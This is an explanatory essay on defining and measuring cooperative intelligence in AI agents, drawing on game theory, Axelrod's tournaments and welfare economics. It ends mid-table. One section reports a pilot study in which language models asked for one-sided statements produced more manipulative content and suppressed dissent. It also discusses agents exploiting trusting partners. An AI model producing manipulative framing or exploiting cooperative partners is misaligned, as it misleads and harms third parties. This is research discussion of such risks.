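# Cooperative intelligence in AI agents: what it means and how to measure it

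## What is cooperative intelligence?

Cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and alongside many kinds of other agents. This paraphrases a definition that Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation gave in 2024. She said it was the most useful one she had found so far and noted that many others were in use. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, including a person, a company, a state or a computer program. Most recent interest has been in programs that use a language model to bargain or share resources on somebody's behalf.

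The loose wording matters to the people who use the term. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment, has a mission to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. It describes cooperative intelligence as "the skills required for promoting cooperation", but admits that researchers have yet to define those skills fully.

Tilli advised reading the term "cooperative intelligence" with social dilemmas in mind. A social dilemma is a situation where each party gains by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if all cooperated. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma.

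### The prisoner's dilemma and its vocabulary

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Column, so two players who reason correctly both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

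A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but going from 1, 1 to 5, 0 isn't, because Column drops from 1 to 0. Going from 5, 0 to 3, 3 isn't one either, because Row loses 2. Calling mutual cooperation better than successful exploitation therefore requires a further rule for weighing Row's loss against Column's gain. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) base their notion of cooperation on Pareto improvements. They say players cooperate when they take mutually beneficial actions even though an outcome worse for them was possible.

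The game is also a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, but each would most like to be the only defector. The Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* contrasts such settings with fully cooperative ones, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the rest, and fully competitive ones, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Families, sports teams and workplaces are all mixed. Dafoe and colleagues note that if two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

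The field concentrates on mixed motives partly because they are common. Another reason, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, is that companies already have a commercial incentive to make their agents work well together when everyone wants the same thing, so that problem is more likely to be solved without help.

### The definition, clause by clause

The clause about goals matters because an agent that cooperates with everybody gets 0 from every defector it meets, and so achieves little. It also matters in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* asks students whether they would choose an AI assistant that always puts the common good first or one that looks after their interests. The course suggests that most people and most companies would choose the second. An agent can't prevent conflicts if nobody deploys it, so a usable notion of cooperative intelligence has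 to leave room for an agent that serves its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

Where agents' goals come from is a separate question. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given, and Tilli's wording does not change that.

Social welfare means how well all the parties do, taken together. The definition doesn't specify how to combine their payoffs or what baseline to compare the result with. When Row defects while Column cooperates, the payoffs sum to 5, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, which is the equilibrium. By simple addition, Row has promoted social welfare relative to the equilibrium, but not relative to what Row could have done. Most people would want the second comparison, and they would have to add that baseline to the definition.

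Requiring a range of environments excludes programs that rely on a narrow trick. A program with the single rule "cooperate in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma" might do very well on the table above and then fail at dividing a fishery. Dafoe and colleagues draw the same contrast for humans, between a narrow cooperative intelligence that solves a limited class of problems and fails when conditions change, and a general kind that can handle personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control.

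The range of partners matters for a different reason. Under the same rules, cooperating earns Row 3 with one Column and 0 with another. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, conclude that social intelligence is relative to the other agents, so a score has no clear meaning until the tester specifies them. "A wide range" of partners is a reasonable aim, but the phrase doesn't specify which partners to include or how much each should count.

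### Where the wording comes from

Half of Tilli's sentence has an older model in *Universal Intelligence*, where Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition of intelligence that would apply to dogs, flies and chat-bots as well as people. They gathered informal definitions from experts, extracted their common features, and turned the result into a formula. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, states the definition in words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The range matters because, on this view, an intelligent agent has to deal with possibilities it can't wholly anticipate, not just cope with one fixed, familiar environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

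The sentence leaves out co-players and welfare. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, add co-players. They reason that one can in principle separate an environment from the strategic agents inside it, so an agent with cooperative intelligence must cope with a wide range of both. They also narrow the goals to those that represent mutual gains.

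The concern with welfare goes back at least to 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperative AI as a field of research that helps individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, "Machines must learn to find common ground", as a starting point for the field, and credits it with presenting cooperative intelligence as a central property that AI should have. In the 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish research that takes the side of one individual who wants to achieve its goals among others from research that takes the side of a social planner who wants a whole population to do well. Tilli's definition joins the individual's aim to the planner's with the word "also", which makes it both attractive and hard to measure.

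Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that cooperation draws on, and illustrate them with simple games.

Understanding means correctly accounting for the consequences of one's actions and for what others will do, believe and want. For example, two researchers, Row and Column, are each choosing between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, but would like company. Row is happy with either problem as long as they both work on it. Knowing Column's preferences would be enough for Row to choose C. Without that knowledge, Row may choose D for fear of ending up alone on C, which leaves both worse off.

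Communication helps when knowing the payoffs isn't enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both go after the stag, a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2. Both may know these payoffs and still hesitate, because hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. One hunter can settle the matter by saying "stag", because if the partner believes the announcement, the announcer does best by carrying it out.

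In the prisoner's dilemma such talk achieves nothing, since whoever promises to cooperate gains by breaking the promise. Commitment is the capability that helps here. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, Column does. Column then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row can be bound by a contract or by a reputation it wants to keep.

Finally, institutions are sets of rules that structure behaviour, from informal norms to constitutions. They can change a game's payoffs or link it to other games. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of repetition. The prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium when played once, but it has several when played indefinitely. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating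 gains 2 in this round and loses 3 in the next. The defection brings no net gain on average if the chance of a next round is at least two in three.

The last item, institutions, fits badly with a definition about one agent's ability, because an institution such as a court isn't a skill of the people who litigate in it. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their list is mostly cognitive skills of agents, with some properties of hardware and institutions mixed in. The Cooperative AI Foundation leaves out the pages on institutions when it assigns the chapter as reading on individual capabilities. The other three items are skills in the ordinary sense, though they can also help an agent cheat others.

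### Rival definitions

The Foundation's definition, "skills required for promoting cooperation", is the broadest of the alternatives. It covers an agent that promotes cooperation between others, such as a mediator or translator with no stake in the outcome. Tilli's definition fits such an agent only awkwardly because it starts from an agent with goals of its own. But the Foundation's definition provides no standard for measuring these skills, such as a range of situations or a test of whether the resulting cooperation benefited anyone.

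Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define cooperative social intelligence much more strictly, as the capability to perform as well as possible among agents whose rewards are the same as one's own. They formalise this with teams, whose members receive identical rewards at every step, like the players on one side in robot soccer. The definition needs no welfare clause, since whatever raises one member's reward raises everyone's on the team. Their formal version also requires the tester to state which environments and partners count, and with what weight. However, it rules out conflicts of interest within a team. Row and Column in the prisoner's dilemma can't be a team, because their payoffs differ whenever only one of them defects.

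Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management, starts from the other end. Most models of intelligence begin with a lone agent and add cooperation later, she observed in the abstract of her talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence* (2022), and she proposed to reverse the picture, with cooperation as the foundation on which human intelligence rests. At its core she put the capacity to read a group's normative environment, the rules that keep behaviour stable and coordinated, and to take part in maintaining it. None of the other definitions includes this upkeep. An agent might find every good bargain open to it and still do nothing when a neighbour breaks the rule that made the bargains possible. On the other hand, Hadfield's wording has no welfare clause, and groups can coordinate very stably around a wasteful or cruel rule. An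 agent that skilfully upheld one would seem to qualify. (That is a lot to hang on an abstract, and she may well have dealt with it in the talk.)

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more mathematical account of social intelligence, based on consistency and compatibility. A consistent agent has bounded external regret with any partner. External regret is usually defined as the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it would have received by always playing the best single action against the same moves by the other side. Compatibility concerns how well members of a population do when paired with one another. The practical aim is an AI agent that cooperates with people from a target population nearly as well as they cooperate with each other.

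The regret condition explicitly protects the agent against exploitation, which the other definitions don't. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, a player who cooperates scores 2 less than by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 less if the other defects, so the regret of two players who keep cooperating grows without limit. On this reading, the condition rules out mutual cooperation, the outcome that Tilli's definition is meant to pick out. The proposal looks better suited to conversation, where the main problem is understanding each other, than to social dilemmas.

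### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Tilli's definition has another problem, which affects every attempt at measurement. "Ability" refers to capability, or what an agent can do, but "in ways that also promote social welfare" describes conduct, which depends on the agent's propensity, or what it tends to do.

Cooperative intelligence, as defined, can be read as either a capability or a propensity. For example, one agent in the prisoner's dilemma might understand the game perfectly and be able to write a conditional contract that gives both players 3, but defect against a trusting partner to get 5. Another might cooperate out of habit, without knowing why, and get 0 against every defector. The first has more cooperative intelligence if it's a capability, and the second has more if it's a propensity. A tester who only watches the moves can't always tell whether an agent that fails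 to cooperate is unable to or not inclined to.

There is some evidence that language models can be able to cooperate without being disposed to. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, gave seven models ten invented civic disputes, over matters such as a bike lane or the site of a shelter. When they asked Claude models to propose a fair compromise, the answers scored 5 out of 5 for usefulness and for preserving dissenting concerns. They also asked for a one-sided statement with the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for the opposition. Across all seven models, this request lowered preservation of dissent by 1.67 points and raised manipulative content by 1.17, compared with an ordinary request for strong but transparent advocacy. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every open request to fake a consensus, but its dissent score fell from 5.0 to 2.8 when it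 was asked for the one-sided statement. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, lost only 0.2, but it had started at 2.9, so its problem was mostly a lack of capability.

Shah and colleagues call this study a pilot. It used only ten synthetic disputes, and the main judge of the answers was itself a Claude model. The models were also writing for a user who had asked for sharper copy, and an agent that supplies it is arguably serving its principal's goals at everyone else's expense. The drop in scores may therefore reflect a conflict between two clauses of Tilli's definition as much as a weak inclination to cooperate. Even so, the study gives good reason not to assume that a model that can cooperate when asked will also do so unasked.

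Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by testing an agent only in settings where it must find mutual gains to achieve its own goal. Self-interest then favors cooperation, so an agent that fails probably lacks a skill. These settings can't show how the agent would treat a trusting partner when a payoff of 5 was within reach.

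## How does it differ from doing a task well or being generous?

Neither an agent's own score nor the combined score of everyone involved is enough to measure cooperative intelligence, though both are easy to record. An agent may score highly by making others worse off, and a group may score highly because one member lets the rest take whatever they like. Many existing tests don't reveal this problem because the two scores always rise and fall together in them.

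### Solo tasks, contests and team games

The simplest kind of test gives one agent a problem, such as a program to write, and checks the answer. Nobody else has a payoff, so the agent can't promote or damage anyone else's welfare. Skill at the task might still carry over to working with others, but *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, suggests that it carries over poorly. It found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload, so the difficulty lies in sharing the work.

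A contest involves another party, but that party's losses are the agent's gains. A chess tournament gives one point for a win and half a point to each player for a draw, so the two players' scores in a game always add up to 1. Games like this, where no move can change the total, are called zero-sum. Dafoe and colleagues point out that two-player zero-sum games give agents no opportunity to learn to cooperate, yet many of the best-known achievements in multi-agent research come from them, including those in backgammon, Go and two-player poker. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

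Two-player zero-sum games are attractive partly because they're tractable. A player who finds an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with Hanabi, a card game in which the value of a strategy depends critically on what the player's teammates do.

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hint tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a particular colour or number. The team scores a point for each card it stacks, up to 25. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good players also consider why a teammate chose a particular hint. For example, if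 the red stack is empty and a player points out a teammate's only red card, the teammate can infer that the card is probably playable, since the hint would otherwise have little use, and play it without being told its number.

This takes a lot of understanding and communication, and it has been hard for language models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, with copies of the same model in every seat. The best averaged around 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The scoring was more lenient than Hanabi's published rules, which give a team 0 if it makes three wrong plays. The study let such teams keep the points they had. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

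Hanabi players all share one score, so the game can't be used to test how a model handles a conflict of interest. A player who cares only about itself has the same best move on every turn as a player who cares only about its teammates. A poor score can be evidence that an agent is bad at coordinating, but a good score isn't evidence of what the agent would do if it could take points from a teammate.

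Even as a measure of coordination, the team's score has limits, because a team can do very well by relying on habits that only its own members share. Earlier programs trained specially for Hanabi reached about 24 points in two-player games with copies of themselves, but Ramesh and colleagues note that they did substantially worse with unfamiliar partners.

### Three agents, ten rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two scores can differ. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. One agent always defects, one always cooperates, and one plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. Each agent plays ten rounds against each of three partners, which use the same three strategies. Each cell gives the agent's points first and the partner's second.

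| Agent | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Own total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10, 10 | 50, 0 | 14, 9 | 74 | 93 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 60 | 170 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 69 | 143 |

Tit-for-tat scores 9 and the defector 14 because tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and loses it 0 to 5. Both then defect in the remaining nine rounds, scoring 1 point each per round.

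Always defect has the highest own total and the lowest joint total, and the reverse is true of always cooperate. Tit-for-tat comes second on both, so a tester who used either total alone would never choose it.

The defector earns 50 of its winning 74 points from the one partner that never retaliates. Without that partner, it would total 24 and tit-for-tat would total 39. The unconditional cooperator leads on the joint total, beating tit-for-tat by 27 points. All 27 come from the match with the defector, where the joint score is 50 instead of 23, though the cooperator itself scores nothing in that match.

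Each time the cooperator cooperates with the defector, it gives up 1 point and its partner gains 4, which many people would consider worthwhile. But never retaliating also rewards defection, an effect the joint total leaves out. In this example, the defector's individual total is higher than tit-for-tat's only because the cooperator never retaliates. Anyone designing a new agent to score well among these partners would therefore have reason to copy the defector.

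For similar reasons, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, also by Tilli, lists altruism (how likely an agent is to benefit others at a material cost to itself) separately from exploitability (how easily others can take advantage of it). It doesn't claim that any property on the list is desirable in itself. It also warns that current language models may cooperate because they are poor strategists, which could falsely reassure testers. If an agent cooperates only because it hasn't noticed the 5 on offer, a better model may notice it and stop cooperating.

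Retaliation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake in the first round. The other copies the defection in round two while the first returns to cooperating, and they take turns defecting until the game ends. Each finishes with 25 points instead of 30. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can support cooperation in one context and fuel conflict in another.

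### What happened in Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two tournaments that ranked programs only by their own points. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, and had every program play every other. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the second tournament's entries working again and ran the competition 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs.

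So an agent can sometimes do best for itself by cooperating, if enough of its partners respond to how it treats them. But cooperating more often than tit-for-tat didn't help. Among the top fifteen programs in the reruns, the four that did so finished twelfth to fifteenth. The runner-up, by Otto Borufsen, cooperated about as often as tit-for-tat but had extra rules for escaping the alternating punishment described above. It won 31% of the runs. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which is a reason not to treat it as the model of a cooperative agent in every setting.

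Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament on points, but it would have come last if the programs had been ranked by matches won. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-ranked them this way in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found that tit-for-tat had no wins at all. It can never outscore a partner, because it only defects after the partner has defected. The rankings by points and by wins were practically unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.10. Anyone who judges agents by wins in a mixed-motive setting, as in chess, will reject an agent for letting its partners do well.

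Rapoport and colleagues also kept points as the measure and changed only the format. They split the programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for every possible grouping. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the program that had come second in the original won 30%. Tit-for-tat did win Axelrod's tournament, but that result depended on how he chose to run and score it, and his scoring didn't measure a program's contribution to the group.

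### How much is a partner's point worth?

If neither total is enough, the obvious remedy is to combine them. Let *w* be the value of a partner's point when the agent's own point is worth 1. Subtracting own totals from joint totals shows that the partners got 19 points from the defector, 74 from tit-for-tat and 110 from the unconditional cooperator. The combined scores are then:

- always defect: 74 + 19*w*
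- tit-for-tat: 69 + 74*w*
- always cooperate: 60 + 110*w*

Always defect ranks first if *w* is below 1/11, tit-for-tat if it is between 1/11 and 1/4, and always cooperate if it is above 1/4. Counting everybody's points equally means setting *w* to 1, well above the point where always cooperate takes the lead. People who consider tit-for-tat the most sensible of the three, as many would from the table, can defend that choice with a weight only by valuing a partner's point at no more than a quarter of their own, which is probably less cooperative than they intend.

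A tester could also set a floor, accepting only agents that are sure of at least 9 points in any ten-round match, whoever the partner is, and then choosing the one with the highest joint total. Tit-for-tat wins under this rule because 9 is the worst it can do, while always cooperate is excluded because it can end up with 0. Requiring an agent to protect its own score before judging it on the joint total seems closer to what people mean by cooperating without being a pushover. But the result depends on the exact floor, because an agent can secure 10 points by always defecting. That would make 10 a natural floor, and tit-for-tat would fail it too.

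*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* sets a much stricter minimum requirement by limiting regret, since even tit-for-tat fails to meet it against an unconditional cooperator.

Tilli's definition specifies no weighting and no minimum, so two testers could accept it, watch the same thirty rounds and rank the agents in opposite orders. The question doesn't arise in the settings Smith and colleagues chose, because agents gain nothing there by exploiting others.

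### Does an agent count if nobody would deploy it?

The Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people to turn down an assistant that cooperates unconditionally. It cites no survey, but the claim is easy to believe, because few people would knowingly let an agent negotiate their rent if it accepted every demand.

This may not bear on the agent's intelligence, since a chess program can be good at chess even if nobody runs it. Under a literal reading of Tilli's definition, which measures success against the agent's own goals, the unconditional cooperator could count as cooperatively intelligent even if few people would want to use it. If its goal is the highest joint total, it has achieved that goal perfectly, because no strategy could get more than 170 points out of matches with these three partners.

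The case for counting deployment is practical, since an agent that nobody uses prevents no conflicts. In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation also asks students why AI companies would train a general dislike of unequal outcomes into their agents only if outside pressure and agreements between companies made them do so. The worry is presumably that a company doing this alone would offer its customers an agent that bargains less well for them than its competitors' agents would.

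That worry has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, which the three agents can illustrate. Suppose two principals each choose an agent, and the agents play ten rounds against each other. If the only choices are always defect and always cooperate, each principal does better with the defector whatever the other sends, and they end up with 10 points each instead of 30. Now add tit-for-tat. If both send it, both get 30, and neither can gain by switching, since a defector would earn 14 and an unconditional cooperator 30. Two entirely self-interested principals can therefore choose agents that cooperate. They can also get stuck with two defectors, because that is also an equilibrium. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a model and a computer tournament to reach a more hopeful conclusion about living organisms, which is that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial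 world and resist invasion once established.

So the deployment objection is a good argument against unconditional generosity but a weak one against cooperation. However, whether principals would deploy an agent shouldn't become the measure of its cooperative intelligence. A buyer who expected to meet the three partners in the table, and cared only about points, would buy the defector. An agent has to appeal to principals before it can do any good, but harmful agents can appeal to them too. (Whether an agent faithfully serves the principal who bought it is a question of alignment.) *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* accepts that financial incentives to deploy agents with certain properties will be strong and the prospects for regulating them limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the central question in those cases may be how to reduce the risks once such agents are in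 use.

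## Whose welfare counts, and how is it added up?

The joint totals for the three agents add up everyone's points. This is one way to measure social welfare, but the definition of cooperative intelligence doesn't require it. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) starts from Abram Bergson's proposal for a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's payoffs into one score for the whole outcome. Bergson held that the function may take whatever mathematical form a person's value judgments favour. Economists generally accepted one restriction, that a Pareto improvement must raise the score, but two people who accept it can still disagree about most bargains.

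### Three deals and three rules

Suppose two parties are bargaining over three deals, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Deal A gives 10 to the first party and 1 to the second, deal B gives 6 and 4, and deal C gives 4.5 to each. No deal is a Pareto improvement on another, so the agreed restriction can't rank them.

Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two payoffs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for what the parties get without a deal. Three common welfare functions are:

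- the sum of payoffs: *u*₁ + *u*₂
- the Nash product, which multiplies the gains over the no-deal point: (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)
- the payoff of the worst-off: min(*u*₁, *u*₂), the smaller of the two payoffs

Economists usually call the first utilitarian and the third egalitarian. (Some versions of the third subtract the no-deal payoffs first, which makes no difference when these are 0.)

| Deal | Payoffs | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
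|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6, 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5, 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

Each rule has a different winner. Recording the second party's payoffs in units a tenth the size would multiply them all by ten.

| Deal | Payoffs | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 20 | 100 | **10** |
| B | 6, 40 | 46 | **240** | 6 |
| C | 4.5, 45 | **49.5** | 202.5 | 4.5 |

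C now has the highest sum and A is now best under the worst-off rule, the reverse of the results before the change. B still has the highest product, because the change multiplied all three products by ten.

### Comparing one party's gains with another's

This matters because there may be no fact about which units are the right ones. Utilities are numbers that represent how much someone prefers each outcome, and economists often derive them from choices between gambles. If the first party's utilities are 0 for no deal, 6 for B and 10 for A, it's indifferent between B for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of no deal. Utilities of 0, 60 and 100 describe the same indifference. The two parties' choices between gambles therefore can't show whether a unit for one equals a unit for the other. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

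Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Using the sum requires comparing differences, such as whether the second party gains more by moving from A to B than the first party loses. Where each person's scale starts doesn't affect which deal has the largest sum. Using the worst-off rule requires comparing levels, since the rule depends on who has less. If the second party's scale started 6 points higher, the deals would give (10, 7), (6, 10) and (4.5, 10.5). A would still have the largest sum, but it would now also be best under the worst-off rule.

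Harsanyi also argued that adopting the worst-off rule does not avoid the issue of comparing differences in welfare, because if people's welfare levels can be compared, the differences can be too. Suppose that utilities come from gambles, and that one person is exactly as well off in situation A as another is in B, and exactly as well off in C as the other is in D. The distance between these two levels is then the same for both people, which gives a common unit for measuring differences.

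Lionel Robbins was an influential opponent of interpersonal comparisons of utility, and many economists still reject them, though Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Harsanyi replies to Robbins that anyone who gives a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most has made such a comparison. He supposes that the same laws relate everyone's utility to their circumstances and psychological traits. We don't know those laws well, so our comparisons will often be wrong, particularly across cultures, but he argues that an estimate can be mistaken without being meaningless. He concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as judging how much others enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy ourselves.

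A test designer can stipulate that one point is worth the same to every player. This is harmless within the test, but it becomes a problem when the results are used as evidence about agents that will bargain for a landlord and a tenant. Even if both measure their gains in pounds, £100 may matter much more to the tenant.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding utilities uses three premises. First, each person's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Second, the preferences of whoever judges the social outcome satisfy the same axioms. Third, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* formulates it, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall.

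It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. By the third premise, two prospects that everyone finds equally good must have the same social score, so the score depends only on people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the social score of the toss must also be halfway between the outcomes' scores. The only rules that always meet this condition are weighted sums, possibly plus a constant.

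The worst-off rule doesn't work this way. Payoffs of (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0 under it, but a coin toss between them scores 5, because each person's expected payoff is 5. Under the unweighted sum, the toss and both outcomes all score 10. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving everything to one person has a reason to reject the second premise.

The argument also leaves the weights open. If the first party's payoffs have a weight of 1 and the second party's have a weight of *w*, then in the original example A has the highest weighted total when *w* is below 4/3, B when it is between 4/3 and 3, and C when it is above 3. Someone who accepts every premise can therefore still choose any of the three deals. Harsanyi acknowledges in a note to the 1955 paper that ruling out negative weights requires an additional postulate.

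Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by supposing that someone judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being put in the place of any member, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational judge would then maximise average utility. This is an attractive picture of impartiality, but it requires the judge to compare different people's utilities.

A more basic objection is that Harsanyi's theorem, even if sound, may not establish that the quantity it adds up is welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics, and Harsanyi records the complaint by Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls that utilities derived from gambles merely express attitudes to gambling. For example, a party that hates risk will give a middling deal a utility close to that of its best deal, because it would rather accept the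 middling deal than gamble on getting the best one. Moving that party from the middling deal to the best one then adds little to the sum, even if the party would enjoy the improvement as much as anybody.

Rawls had made the position of the worst-off the main test of a society. Harsanyi (1975) also criticized this principle, arguing in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that it would lead to absurd decisions. Deal A might illustrate this if it gave the two parties 1,000 and 4.4. The worst-off rule would still prefer C, which would give one party 995.5 less and the other 0.1 more. Judging that choice absurd requires comparing the two parties' payoffs, but the worst-off rule already requires the same comparison.

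### Nash's argument for the product

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He assumed that both were highly rational, had equal bargaining skill and knew each other's preferences. He set each person's utility for no agreement at zero and treated the units of utility as arbitrary, so changing either person's units couldn't change the answer. He also allowed the two to agree on a lottery between deals.

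Nash added three conditions. The parties won't settle on a deal if another would give both of them more. If the possible payoffs are symmetrical between them, they gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a set of options, they will still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The example shows how these conditions lead to the deal with the largest product. Since units are arbitrary, we can divide the first party's payoffs by 6 and the second party's by 4. B becomes (1, 1), A becomes about (1.67, 0.25) and C becomes (0.75, 1.125). B's payoffs now sum to 2, and no deal has a higher sum. Nash draws a large square around all the possibilities. The square is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge along the line where payoffs sum to 2. If everything in the square were available, the first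 two conditions would select (1, 1). By the third condition, the parties still choose (1, 1) when only the original possibilities remain. The same construction works for any bargaining problem in which both sides can gain and lotteries are allowed.

Nash also gives an example of barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, they trade everything except Bill's box and Jack's hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56. The higher sum has no meaning in Nash's framework because Bill's units and Jack's aren't comparable.

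The main dispute is over the independence condition. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. The paper replaces independence with a monotonicity requirement, and its solution gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could have achieved (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*). In the three-deal example, the parties could have got at most 10 and 4.5. With lotteries allowed, the solution is a 73% chance of B and a 27% chance of A, which gives each party about 71% of its maximum.

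Under Nash's rule, improving a deal for one party can also leave that party worse off. If the second party's payoff from A rises from 1 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, A's product becomes 25, which beats B's 24. The parties then switch to A, and the second party's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, or only to about 3.1 if they can choose a lottery between the deals.

The product also depends on what each party could get without the other. If the first party had an outside offer worth 5, A's product would be 5, B's would be 4, and C would be worse for the first party than walking away, so A would be chosen. This dependence is reasonable in an account of what hard bargainers should expect, but it's harder to defend in a measure of social welfare, because a party with a better fallback can get a larger share whether or not it deserves or needs more.

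### Cooperative agents that can't agree

Instead of choosing a welfare function, one could require only that agents reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. Baumann recommends this as a key goal for learning agents, partly because it's weak enough to be realistic. But Deals A, B and C all qualify, so two agents that both aim for a Pareto-optimal deal still have to agree on which one, and they may fail to do so even if neither tries to exploit the other.

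*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this failure in a hypothetical setting where two principals, such as companies, train agents separately and then let them interact. If the principals chose different welfare functions, the agents differ over the principle for selecting among mutually beneficial outcomes, which the paper calls a normative disagreement. The simplest example is a game in which two friends each choose a concert without consulting the other.

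| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

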